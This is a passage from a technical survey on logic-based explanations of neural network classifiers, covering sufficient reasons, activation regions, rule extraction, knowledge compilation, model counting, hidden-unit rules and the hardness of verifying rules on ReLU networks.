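A rule that requires exact values applies to very few inputs, even if it is short. Widening each value to a range makes the rule more general. In Darwiche's example, a patient's diabetes and blood type A are enough to force a classifier's answer. The answer would be the same with blood type B, so the wider reason is "diabetes, and blood type A or B". Widening doesn't help with pixels that can only be on or off, because allowing both values is the same as leaving the pixel out of the rule.

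In 2023, Izza and colleagues proposed widening ranges in small steps and checking after each step that the prediction still holds. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, point out that small steps need many solver calls, while large ones can overshoot and leave the range too narrow. Their first method, Onestep, instead solves one optimisation problem for each end of the range to find the nearest value at which the label could change, and stops just short of it.

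For the two-pixel image (0.9, 0.8), Onestep first widens the range of x1 while x2 stays at 0.8. The label changes when x1 falls to 0.2, so x1 can take any value above that. Onestep then widens the range of x2, but the label must stay the same for every allowed value of x1. x2 can fall almost to 0.4, but it cannot rise above 0.8, because x1 might be only just above 0.2. The resulting rule covers 32% of all possible images, whereas the original reason covered a single image.

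Because the range for x1 is so wide, the range for x2 cannot extend upward. Rocha Filho and colleagues' second method, Twostep, is meant to avoid this by first widening each range part of the way, then widening them all as far as possible. If the first pass goes halfway, the final rule allows x1 above 0.3 and x2 between 0.4 and 0.9, excluding the end points. This rule covers 35% of all images, close to the maximum of 36% for a rule of this form.

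Rocha Filho and colleagues tested both methods on 12 datasets, using networks whose single hidden layer had one unit per input. The table shows results for five of the datasets, with Twostep's first pass going a quarter of the way. Coverage is the average number of examples in the dataset that fit a rule, including the example the rule was made for.

| Dataset | Features | Examples | Coverage, Onestep | Coverage, Twostep | Time, Onestep (s) | Time, Twostep (s) |
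|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 4 | 748 | 149.6 | 157.8 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Banknotes | 4 | 1,372 | 25.2 | 33.3 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Glass types | 9 | 214 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 569 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.70 | 3.02 |
| Radar signals | 34 | 351 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.94 | 4.02 |

The largest improvement, 72.6%, was on the glass dataset, where it meant covering about one more example. On datasets with 13 or more features, each rule covered almost no examples besides the one it explained. Rocha Filho and colleagues acknowledge this loss of coverage, and it would probably be at least as severe for an image with 784 pixels. They also start from a minimal reason, so they may miss a shorter one that would have covered more examples.

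### Explanations without proof

Heuristic methods give explanations quickly but do not prove them correct. One of the best known, Anchors, looks for conditions that almost always lead to the same prediction on sampled inputs. For images, it divides the picture into segments and selects some as the explanation.

Rocha Filho and colleagues give an example of an Anchors rule that classifies an iris as versicolor if its sepal width is at most 3.0 and its petal length is more than 1.5. Many irises of another species, virginica, also meet both conditions, so each one that a classifier correctly labels as virginica is a counterexample to the rule.

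Wu and colleagues tested Anchors on 100 MNIST images by keeping the segments it selected and replacing the rest with parts of other images. The prediction stayed the same through 10 replacements for 85 of the images, but through 1,000 replacements for only 37. Anchors' explanations averaged 495 pixels, compared with 181 for VeriX, but Anchors took 13 seconds per image and VeriX took 175.

The test was strict because one failure in 1,000 counted against an explanation, even though the explanations were only meant to hold in almost all cases. The test also replaced the background completely, while VeriX's guarantee covers only changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, so VeriX's reasons might also fail under many of these replacements.

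Ignatiev and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using a solver to check a heuristic explanation and, if it holds, to remove any features it doesn't need. If the explanation fails, the solver's counterexample shows where it is wrong.

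## Can a whole classifier be written out as logic?

A sufficient reason explains one decision, but researchers can also write out every decision of a small network exactly. A ReLU network can be written as a list of regions of the input space, with a linear formula for the scores in each region. A network whose inputs and units are all on/off can be written as a logical formula. Both descriptions soon become too long to read as the network grows, but a computer can still use the logical formula to answer questions that a yes/no solver cannot, such as how many possible images the network classifies as a 1.

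### A ReLU network as a list of regions

To describe a whole ReLU network, one can list every activation pattern that some input produces, along with the inputs that produce it and the linear formula for them. For the two-pixel network, the earlier table of on/off cases reduces to two rules:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then y = x1 − x2, so the image is "different" if x1 − x2 ≥ 0.6 and "same" otherwise.
- If x2 ≥ x1, then y = x2 − x1, so the image is "different" if x2 − x1 ≥ 0.6 and "same" otherwise.

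When the pixels are equal, both units are off, but both formulas also give 0, so this case doesn't need a separate rule. Unlike the earlier rules about the sum of the pixels, these two cover every image.

Two patterns can share a formula, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) point out in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. This happens, for example, when every unit in a later layer is off in both. Merging the regions of such patterns shortens the list, but with typical weights most patterns have their own formula.

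A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns, though some may never occur. With one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a straight line if there are two inputs. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, cite a formula from 1975 for the largest number of regions that such boundaries can create. With n units and d inputs, it is the number of ways to choose at most d of the n units:

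| Units in the layer | 2 inputs | 10 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 211 | 616,666 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 19 trillion | 1.3 × 10^30 |

With two inputs, the list of patterns stays manageable even for a layer of 100 units, but with 784 pixels as inputs, all 2^n patterns are possible for a layer of n units when n is at most 784.

In deeper networks, a narrow early layer limits the number of regions. Serra and colleagues' upper bound is 23 regions for a digit classifier with one unit in its first layer and 21 in its second, and about 2.4 million for one with 11 units in each layer.

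Real networks may have far fewer patterns than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick prove that with random weights, the average number of patterns in a given volume grows no faster than N to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth. They also trained networks on MNIST and counted about N²/2 patterns in each flat, two-dimensional slice of the image space, or 1,800 for 60 units. Training barely changed the number. But their bound is below 2^N only for networks with more units than inputs, so it doesn't imply a short list for a small network that reads 784 pixels.

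Serra and colleagues counted the regions of trained MNIST classifiers exactly. Each network had 22 hidden units in two layers, which allows at most 4.2 million on/off combinations. They used a mixed-integer program like Fischetti and Jo's and had the solver find every combination that some image produces. The time this took depended on how the units were divided between the layers. The median time for networks with 19 units followed by 3 was about 450,000 times the median for networks with 1 followed by 21.

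*Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) considers listing the regions of larger networks prohibitive and uses a sample of patterns to estimate a lower limit on the number of regions. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) cites several other algorithms that list regions, some by starting in one region and moving to its neighbours, but even a faster algorithm would have to list the same number of regions.

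Even the description of a single region can be unreadable. In a digit classifier with two layers of 11 units, one region can need 22 conditions and 10 score formulas, each with 784 weights. That is about 25,000 numbers, while the network itself has fewer than 9,000.

### NN2Rules

Rules are easier to read if each condition concerns a single feature. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts ReLU networks into such rules exactly, provided every input is a category, such as a colour or an age group.

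In their example, a network predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Each category has an input that is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. Every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so the two hidden units simplify to:

- n1 = max{0, 3·red + medium + big − 3}
- n2 = max{0, red + medium + big − 1}

The network answers "ripe" if n1 + n2 − 1 is at least 0. The algorithm turns this into rules as follows:

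1. For each first-layer unit, it picks a value for one feature at a time, always in the same order. It stops as soon as the remaining features can no longer switch the unit on or off. If the tomato is red, both sums are 0 or 1, so each unit outputs medium + big. If it is yellow, neither sum can be above 0, so both units output 0.
2. For each unit in the next layer, it combines compatible rules and adds up their formulas. For red tomatoes, n1 + n2 − 1 becomes 2·(medium + big) − 1. For yellow ones, it is −1.
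3. It repeats the first step within each of these cases. A red tomato gives 1 if it is medium or big and −1 if it is small.

The result is two rules for "ripe", one for red, medium tomatoes and one for red, big tomatoes. All others are "not ripe".

The fixed order of features makes the second step much faster. Two rules are compatible only if the shorter one is the beginning of the longer one, so the program can match up two sorted lists in a single pass. If six units had 100 rules each, trying every combination would take a trillion checks. But the fixed order can split one rule into several. For example, the single rule "red and not small" would have covered both kinds of ripe tomato.

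Lal and Mithal tested the algorithm on four datasets, using networks with hidden layers of six and three units. The table counts only rules for the positive class, such as "high income":

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Distinct positive training examples | Exact rules | Rules that fit at least one training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 | 134 |
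| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 | 242 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 414 | 182 | 163 |

The exact rules always agree with the network, but on the first two datasets they outnumber the positive training examples by six or seven to one. A likely reason is that box-shaped rules fit slanted boundaries poorly, as with the toy classifier. The fixed order of features probably adds more rules. The number of activation patterns can't explain the excess, because nine hidden units can produce at most 512.

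Dropping the rules that fit no training example makes the income list much shorter, and the shorter list still agrees with the network on 99.2% of the test examples. However, the shortened lists for nursery admissions and cars matched the network on only 53% and 54% of the test examples the network misclassified. Towell and Shavlik's rules had the same weakness 30 years earlier.

### A network of on/off units as a logical formula

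A step unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. If its inputs are also 0 or 1, a logical formula can describe it exactly. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a unit that outputs 1 if

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

If C is 0, either A or B is enough, because 1.15 and 0.95 are both above 0.52. If C is 1, A alone gives a sum of 0.10 and B alone gives −0.10, but together they give 1.05. The unit therefore computes:

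(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)

This is the same as the M-of-N rule "at least 2 of {A, B, not C}". The exact weights no longer matter. For example, a unit that tests whether A + B − C ≥ 1 has the same formula.

To translate a whole network, Shi and colleagues turn each unit into a small logical circuit and connect the circuits the same way as the units. Max pooling requires only a logical "or", because the largest of several 0/1 values is 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1.

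### Decision diagrams and counting

Checking every combination of inputs works for three inputs, but a unit with 256 inputs has about 10^77 combinations. A decision diagram is a flowchart that asks about the inputs in a fixed order and merges paths that lead to the same remaining question. For the unit above, the first two questions are about A and B:

- If both are 1, they contribute 2.10, so the output is 1 whatever C is.
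- If both are 0, the sum cannot reach 0.52, so the output is 0.
- If only A is 1, the rest of the sum must be at least −0.63. If only B is 1, it must be at least −0.43. In both cases, the output is 1 exactly when C is 0, so both paths lead to the same question about C.

The diagram has four questions, whereas a full tree would have seven. With more inputs, the difference in size can be enormous. Darwiche explains that this method of merging paths was first developed for naive Bayes classifiers, which are based on probabilities.

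The diagram also makes it easy to count the inputs that give an output of 1. The count starts at the last question, about C, which leads to 1 for half of its inputs. If A is 1, the output is 1 for the half of the inputs with B = 1 and for half of the rest, which makes three quarters. If A is 0, the output is 1 for one quarter. These average to one half, so four of the eight inputs give 1. Each question takes one calculation, so the time depends on the size of the diagram, not on the number of possible inputs.

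A SAT solver, by contrast, determines whether any input gives 1 and, if so, provides an example. To count all such inputs, one would have to exclude each example and run the solver again, which is infeasible if there are 10^70 of them.

Logical circuits allow the same kind of counting if they have two properties:

- **The parts joined by "and" share no inputs.** Their counts can then be multiplied. "Not C" has one solution and "A or B" has three, so "not C and (A or B)" has three.
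- **The parts joined by "or" are never true together.** Their counts can then be added. One half of the unit's formula requires C to be 0 and the other requires it to be 1, so the total is 3 + 1 = 4.

"A or B" breaks the second condition, but rewriting it as "A, or B without A" gives 2 + 1 = 3.

The circuit for a whole network usually lacks these properties, because different units use the same inputs. Knowledge compilation converts a formula into a form that makes counting and similar tasks easy. Shi and colleagues compile their networks into sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), which can be far smaller than ordinary decision diagrams because they can branch on whole formulas, not just single inputs. The program works from the pixels to the output, combining diagrams at each step. The diagrams can grow each time, so the final one may be too large to build.

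Compilers can also contain mistakes. Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, note that existing compilers don't guarantee that their output matches the original formula. Their program generates a proof that the two match, and a formally verified checker confirms the proof. This method worked for all but the largest compiled formulas from a recent model counting competition.

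### What a compiled digit classifier revealed

Shi and colleagues compiled networks that distinguish two USPS digits, after reducing the 16 × 16 images to black and white. The first layer moves a 3 × 3 filter across the image in steps of two pixels, producing a 7 × 7 grid. The second moves a 2 × 2 filter across that grid, also in steps of two, producing a 3 × 3 grid. A final unit turns these nine values into a decision. Shi and colleagues trained the networks with smooth S-shaped units and then replaced these with step units. The compiled version exactly reproduces the network with step units.

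The classifier for the digits 0 and 1 was 98.74% accurate on the test images and compiled into a sentential decision diagram (SDD) with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections. The SDD is too large for a person to read, but small enough to use for answering questions about all 2^256 possible images.

Darwiche's example of three white pixels that force the answer 0 comes from this network. The other 253 pixels can take any value, so the rule covers one eighth of all possible images. For one image of a 1, the shortest reason consisted of two white pixels in the centre and black patches on either side. These reasons are much easier to read than the 500-pixel reasons for MNIST classifiers in the previous section, but they are no more sensible. Shi and colleagues kept the three white pixels and filled in the rest to look like a 1. The network still classified the image as a 0, as the rule guarantees.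 They also made an image that looks like a 0 but contains the pixels that force a 1.

Most pixels could change the decision in only one direction. For example, turning a certain pixel white might change the classification of some images from 0 to 1, but never from 1 to 0. This is a monotonicity rule in Wurm's sense, proved for every possible image.

Other pixels had no effect. Many of these were along the right and bottom edges, which the filters don't reach. More surprisingly, a block near the middle also had no effect. Only one second-layer unit used those pixels, and the compiled circuit showed that this unit's output never affected the final decision. Testing sample images could have suggested this, but not proved it.

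Shi and colleagues conclude that the network learned only which groups of pixels best separate the training images, not the concepts of 0 and 1. That seems fair for this network, but the network's design is so restricted that the conclusion may not apply to larger networks.

**Robustness over all images.** Shi and colleagues then trained two networks to tell 1 from 2. The networks had the same design but different random starting weights. For each one, they calculated how many pixels one has to flip, from black to white or the reverse, to change the answer:

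| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average flips needed, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Most flips needed for any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average flips needed, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

For example, the three-input unit outputs 1 for four combinations of A, B and C. Only one of them, with A and B on and C off, still gives 1 after any single flip, so the other three need one flip to change the answer. A second round of the test removes that combination too, so it needs two flips. The average for the four combinations is therefore 1.25 flips. For the digit networks, the program does the same with compiled circuits, counting the images that remain after each round without listing them. It then repeats the process for the other class.

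The two networks' accuracies differ by only 1.25 percentage points, but averaged over all 2^256 images, Network 1 needs more than three times as many flips. Almost all of those images look like random noise, though, and the gap is much smaller on the test images, so this average is a poor measure of robustness on real digits. The average for test images can also be calculated without compiling the network, by running a SAT solver on each image.

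The units in these networks are easy to translate because they have few inputs. Shi and colleagues also trained a much wider unit, connected to all 256 pixels. Their faster method for such units needs whole-number weights, so they kept only a few digits of each weight. Accuracy at telling 0s from 1s was about 97.8% with one digit per weight and 98.6% with two.

The diagram's maximum size is proportional to the number of inputs times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each extra digit kept in the weights makes their whole-number versions about ten times larger, so the diagram can grow tenfold too. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory. Rounding to two digits seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, but the resulting logic describes the rounded unit, not the original.

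### Counting in binarised networks

Binarised networks allow only the weights 1 and −1. If the inputs are also on/off, every hidden unit is exactly an M-of-N rule, and its decision diagram stays small. A unit with 784 inputs needs at most about 154,000 nodes, but combining the units is harder.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, build decision diagrams for entire binarised networks. They tried to cover all possible inputs for five classifiers of shrunken, black-and-white MNIST digits, with a limit of eight hours each:

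| Inputs | Hidden units | Test accuracy | Time for all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12.2% | Almost none |
| 16 | 32 | 28.6% | 0.8 seconds |
| 16 | 96 | 25.1% | 28 seconds |
| 36 | 25 | 27.1% | 3 hours |
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | Not finished |

The networks that could be compiled were hardly useful as classifiers, since guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time. Shi and colleagues were probably able to compile networks with 256 input pixels because each unit took input from only a small part of the image or grid and the networks had only two classes.

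Local queries are much easier, as they are for solvers. Zhang and colleagues analysed networks with 784 inputs and up to 200 hidden units by considering only images within a few pixel flips of a given digit. One of these networks was 88.2% accurate. There are 15.7 billion images within four flips of a given image, and building the diagram for them took an average of 6.6 seconds. For eight of ten test digits, no change of up to six pixels made the network answer wrongly. The counts can also show which wrong answers occur. For example, every error within two flips of the test image of a 1 was a 2.

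For larger networks, it is faster to estimate the count. In 2019, Baluta and colleagues did this for binarised networks with a general-purpose counting program. Such programs add random conditions, for example that an even number of certain pixels must be white. Each condition removes about half of the remaining solutions. If 50 solutions remain after 20 conditions, the estimate is 50 × 2^20, or about 52 million. With the usual settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number.

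Zhang and colleagues compared these estimates with their exact counts. Of 115 estimates, 89 (77%) were within the stated range, which is close enough to 80% that the shortfall could be due to chance. Their exact method was 5 to 1,340 times faster than the approximation on these queries.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, describe the binarised networks that earlier solver-based methods could handle as "toy-sized", with hundreds of units and a few layers. Their approximate counter treats each unit as a single M-of-N constraint instead of breaking it into many small logical clauses. They tested it on 960 queries from Baluta and colleagues, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per query. It finished 868, compared with 816 for the best earlier approximate counter and 424 for an exact one. A version that also produces a checkable certificate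 finished 832, and the checker confirmed 827 of those.

Yes/no answers were much easier to get. Yang and colleagues' solver answered all 960 queries within 75 seconds each, but for 835 of them it established only that a counterexample exists. Finding out whether such counterexamples are rare or common requires a count.

Yes/no solvers can also handle more realistic binarised networks. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) checked convolutional networks that classify MNIST digits and small colour photographs. Their solver was 338 to 2,441 times faster than an exact verifier for ordinary networks of the same design. In most cases, the binarised and ordinary networks had a similar share of images that were both correctly classified and proved safe.

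## Can rules about hidden units be found and then proved?

Some rules about hidden units can be found and then proved, but researchers have proved very few so far. The usual approach is to derive a candidate rule from examples with a fast method, then use a solver to try to prove it. Most studies stop after the first step and only measure how often the rule is right on test images.

Conditions on hidden units can be much shorter than conditions on pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, while a late layer in a small classifier may have only 32 units, each combining information from many pixels. But someone then has to work out what those units respond to.

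In the two-pixel network, suppose that h1 and h2 are both at most 0.57 for every "same" image in a sample, and that at least one of them is 0.65 or more for every "different" image. A typical algorithm puts its thresholds halfway between these values, which gives the rule "if h1 ≤ 0.61 and h2 ≤ 0.61, then same". This rule holds for every image in the sample but not for every possible image. The image (0.605, 0) meets both conditions, but its y is 0.605, so its class is "different". A solver could find this counterexample, and lowering both thresholds to 0.57 makes the rule true.

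The solver's model also has to include the layers before the hidden units. No image switches on both h1 and h2, so y never exceeds 0.57. Without the earlier layers, the model would let each unit take any value up to 0.57 independently, so y could reach 1.14 and the corrected rule would look false.

### Prophecy

The tool in *Prophecy* automates both steps:

1. It runs a set of images through the network and records each unit's value in a chosen layer, or just whether the unit is on or off.
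2. It labels each image with the property of interest, such as the predicted class.
3. It fits a decision tree that predicts the label from the recorded values.
4. It follows each path through the tree that ends in a group of images with the same label, and turns the conditions along that path into a rule.
5. For a given label, it passes the rule that covers the most training images to the solver Marabou.

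Two measures describe a rule's performance on test images. Precision is the share of images meeting the rule's conditions for which its conclusion is right. Recall is the share of all images with the property in question that meet the conditions. The developers give three example rules for an MNIST classifier:

| Conclusion | Layer | Test precision | Test recall | Solver result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
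| The digit is 5 | Last layer, 10 units | 100% | 78.2% | Proved within a limited range |
| The digit is 2 | Layer before it, 32 units | 94.7% | 18.4% | Partly proved |
| The network is wrong | Layer before it, 32 units | 80% | 30% | None reported |

The proof for 5 took 15 seconds, but it does not cover every image that meets the rule's conditions. The tool limits each pixel, and each unit in the layer, to the range of values found in the 4,332 training images that fit the rule. The proof therefore does not apply to a new image that has ink where none of those images had any.

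The rule for 5 also reveals little about the network, because its conditions apply directly to the ten digit scores. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit on every other score. All these limits are below 2,202.6 except the one for 9, which is 2,664, so only the comparison with 9 could have needed a solver.

The rule for 2 is a better test because it uses the on/off states of units in an earlier layer. Marabou proved that none of the digits from 4 to 9 can outscore 2 within the limited range, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The network therefore classifies every image in that range as 0, 1, 2 or 3. The whole attempt took 20 minutes.

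If an attempt fails, the tool fixes the layer's values to those of a single training image and tries again. If that also fails, it fixes the pixels too. Neither retry can show anything new, because the layer's values already determine the output.

A solver cannot prove the third rule, because nobody knows the right answer for every possible image. The developers faced the same problem with a network that predicts the noise from an aircraft wing. They replaced "the prediction is nearly right" with "the prediction stays close to the range seen in training", which a solver can check. They report no result for this query.

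Rules about hidden units can also help prove that every input meeting condition A gives an output meeting condition B. One can look for a hidden-layer condition C, then use the solver to prove that A guarantees C and that C guarantees B. Each of these proofs involves only part of the network, which may make it easier.

The developers also tried the first step on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. They looked for rules that predict whether CLIP will classify a photograph of a car or truck correctly. The tree could choose from 263,168 recorded values but had only about 350 training images, so some values were likely to fit by chance. The rule for correct answers had 100% precision on the training images and 67% on the test images. The reported percentages imply that CLIP was right on 100 of the 149 test images, so choosing images at random would also have had about 67% precision.

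### High precision, limited coverage

Feature-guided analysis uses similar trees to detect features of an image, such as a shadow on a runway. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study of this method on new data, including MNIST. They looked for rules for the ten digits and four groups of digits. For each feature, they kept only the rule that covered the most training images. They evaluated these rules on test images but did not try to prove them.

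| Feature | Conditions | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 99.90% | 90.17% |
| 7 | 27 | 99.81% | 52.87% |
| 2 or 7 | 42 | 98.66% | 33.42% |
| Line (1, 4 or 7) | 10 | 100% | 28.73% |
| Circle (0, 6, 8 or 9) | 52 | 99.03% | 30.16% |
| Average of all 14 | 23.4 | 99.63% | 60.30% |

Out of 1,000 images of a 7, the rule for 7 would pick out about 529, along with about one image of another digit. The rule is useful for getting a reliable answer when it applies, but it doesn't explain how the network recognises almost half of the 7s. Other paths through the tree cover the rest, but each covers fewer images and adds another rule to read.

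Precision was much higher than in the original study, where it averaged about 75% on runway and street images. One reason may be that MNIST has far more training examples. Another is that six of the ten single-digit rules use the last layer's scores. For example, the rule for 3 requires the score for 3 to be above 7, so it is unsurprising that the rule is nearly always right.

Formica and colleagues consider the rules short enough for engineers to interpret. That seems optimistic for 23 conditions on unnamed units, although some conditions are redundant. For example, the rule for 1 requires the same unit to be above 4.34 and above 5.34, so the first condition is unnecessary.

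The rule for 0 made no mistakes on the more than 800 test images that met its conditions, but a sample of that size could still miss rare failures.

Recall also depends heavily on the network. Two other MNIST networks gave average recalls of 76% and 82%, with precision still above 99.5%. When Formica and colleagues retrained one of these designs on different parts of the data, average recall ranged from 75% to 85%.

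They then tried all 375 groups of two to four digits. The ten with the highest training recall included "1 or 6" but none of the groups they had chosen for visual similarity. They suggest that the network's reasoning does not follow human reasoning, but the evidence is weak. The top ten also included "0 or 6", "4 or 9" and "1 or 7", which do look alike, and the "line" group missed the top ten by less than one percentage point.

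### Rules for every class

A full set of rules might replace the network, though a rule for one group of images doesn't. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroLogic, a method that builds such a set. For each class, it picks the hidden units that contribute most and gives each a threshold that best separates that class from the others. Each training image then produces a pattern of yes/no answers, one per unit. The rule for the class is the list of patterns its training images produce. A new image is assigned to the class if it matches a pattern on that list and none on the other classes' lists.

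For an MNIST network with four layers of 256 units, NeuroLogic used about 18 units and listed an average of 1,637 patterns per class. The rules classified 89.38% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.64% for the network. These accuracies imply a fidelity between 87.0% and 91.7%. These results are based on measurement rather than proof. Geng and colleagues do use a mixed-integer program, but only to fit boxes around data points in a small dataset of iris flowers.

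The individual units are easier to understand than the lists. Geng and colleagues displayed the weights of some first-layer units as images and saw rough templates of digits. Two units resembled a 1 leaning in different directions, and two others resembled the upper and lower halves of a 5. When they replaced the units' thresholds with a count of the pixels that match each template, accuracy fell to 83.44%, so the templates capture much of what the rules use, but not all of it.

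NeuroLogic can also handle ResNet50, a much larger photograph classifier, by using only the units that feed its output layer. The rules were 71.27% accurate, compared with 76.13% for the network. To name the units, Geng and colleagues hid parts of photographs and checked which parts a unit needed to pass its threshold. This gave rules such as "if there is a nose, ears and legs, then English springer", a breed of dog. The names are human judgements and can be inconsistent. For example, Geng and colleagues describe the same unit as responding to a garbage truck's surroundings in one passage and to the truck's body in another.

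Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, extract shorter rules from a model built for the purpose. They train a small network to guess the class from a 7 × 7 patch of the image. A second network takes the whole image and the guesses for all its patches as input. The rules contain conditions on single pixels and on the guesses. One rule for the digit 9 requires three patches around the loop to look like parts of a 9 and a patch near the bottom not to look like part of an 8.

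| | MNIST | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1,825 | 22,233 |
| Average conditions per rule | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Average training images covered per rule | 473 | 6 |
| Measured fidelity on test images | 99.05% | 76.55% |

Boutay and colleagues count an image as agreement with the model if no rule applies to it. Excluding these images barely changes the fidelity for digits but lowers it to about 69% for photographs. The short rules also leave out some of the complexity, because each condition on a patch depends on the first network's guess, which the rules do not explain.

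### Networks built from rules

Another option is to train a network that is already a set of rules, so no rules need to be extracted. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl, 2026) describes a network with hidden units that each compute an "and" of selected inputs, followed by one output unit that computes an "or". A mixed-integer program chooses the connections, balancing errors against the number of connections. Average accuracy on nine small datasets was 98.97%, higher than for four other rule and tree learners.

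These networks accept only yes/no inputs, have one hidden layer and separate only two classes. Training is also slow. On a dataset with more than 48,000 examples, accuracy was only 80.28% after two hours. Starting from rules found by a fast approximate method gave 84.75% accuracy after five minutes.

Leandro's networks, whose weights settle at −1, 0 or 1, lose more accuracy. Average accuracy ranged from 47% to 71% across six datasets and three training methods. One method never reached whole-number weights in ten attempts on a breast cancer dataset. The MONK-3 puzzle was the only problem for which a formula could be read from the network without approximation.

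### Recovering a hidden labelling rule

People can also find a rule by studying a network's units directly. For a 2023 challenge on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a researcher invented a rule that split the MNIST images into two roughly equal groups. The researcher trained a small network on the resulting labels and invited others to work out the rule from the network, which labelled 95.58% of the test images correctly. The hints included an image of a 1 and a statement that one sentence could describe the rule.

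The successful team studied a layer of 200 units. For each unit, they generated an image that strongly activated it, and they noticed two common patterns, a 1 and the negative of a 1. They also plotted the layer's values for the MNIST images in two dimensions, and the points formed a V. The 1 from the hint was at the end of one arm, and its negative lay in the direction of the other.

By trial and error, the team found a formula that scores each image by its similarity to the 1 from the hint. It subtracts 0.5 from each pixel of the hint image, multiplies the result by the corresponding pixel of the image being scored, and adds up the products. Images with a high or low score get one label, and those in the middle get the other. The challenge's author confirmed the solution, which matched the network's answers on 96.2% of the images.

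The team then tested whether the network worked this way. They had identified 48 units that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that seemed to do nothing. Setting the 31 units to zero gave misleading results because zero was not their normal value when they detected nothing, so the team set units to their lowest recorded values instead. Disabling either group of detectors reduced performance to chance on the images that group was supposed to detect, but had little effect on the other group's images.

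In a stricter test, the team replaced each unit's value with the value it had on another image for which their explanation predicted a similar response. Between 93% and 94% of the network's labels stayed the same. This is good evidence for the explanation on MNIST images, but not a proof.

This rule would probably have been hard to find by formal search, because a solver can test a formula or optimise a threshold, but someone has to supply the form of the rule. Here, the important step was recognising a 1 and its negative in the pictures, and the hint made that easier. A decision tree might have predicted the labels from many separate thresholds without revealing the similarity score behind them.

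A solver would be more useful for studying where the network departs from the rule. The score is a weighted sum of pixels, so it fits directly into a mixed-integer program. For a given digit, the solver could check whether any small change to the image makes the network's label differ from the rule's. It could also search for how far above or below a threshold the score must be for the network and the rule to agree on all nearby images. There may be no margin that guarantees agreement on all possible images, because the network learned the rule only from handwritten digits.

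## How hard is it to check a rule in the worst case?

Wurm proves that checking a rule on a ReLU network is co-NP-complete for all four types of rule. This means that a "no" answer is quick to confirm given the right evidence, but no method is fast on every network unless P equals NP. P is the class of yes/no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. NP is the class of yes/no questions whose "yes" answers a computer can confirm in polynomial time, given the right evidence. Most researchers believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

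The first half of the proof shows that a "no" answer can be confirmed quickly. As evidence, Wurm uses a counterexample's activation pattern and a list of which linear conditions in the rule it meets, because the counterexample's own pixel values could have endless digits. Once the pattern and list are fixed, all the constraints are linear, so linear programming can quickly confirm that a matching counterexample exists.

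The hard part is finding the right pattern among exponentially many. If every unit were linear, no search would be needed, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a single linear program would be enough.

### Turning a logical formula into a network

The second half of the proof shows that a fast rule checker could solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem in NP. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses with three conditions each, such as "p or q or not r". Solving 3SAT means deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Any problem in NP can be rewritten in this form, so a fast method for 3SAT would prove that P equals NP.

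Wurm turns the formula into a network and a rule, so that any satisfying assignment is a counterexample to the rule. The main component is a clamp, which limits a value u to the range from 0 to 1. Two ReLU units compute it as max{0, u} − max{0, u − 1}.

Take the two clauses "p or q" and "not p or not q". (Formulas with only two conditions per clause are easy to solve, so the proof needs three, but the construction is the same.) The network has an input x1 for p and an input x2 for q, both between 0 and 1. It computes:

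- t1 = clamp(2·x1 − 1), for "p is true", and f1 = clamp(1 − 2·x1), for "p is false"
- t2 = clamp(2·x2 − 1) and f2 = clamp(1 − 2·x2), which do the same for q
- c1 = clamp(t1 + t2) and c2 = clamp(f1 + f2), for the two clauses
- output = max{0, c1 + c2 − 1}

The rule to check is "if both inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". Here are four inputs:

| x1 | x2 | t1 | f1 | t2 | f2 | c1 | c2 | Output |
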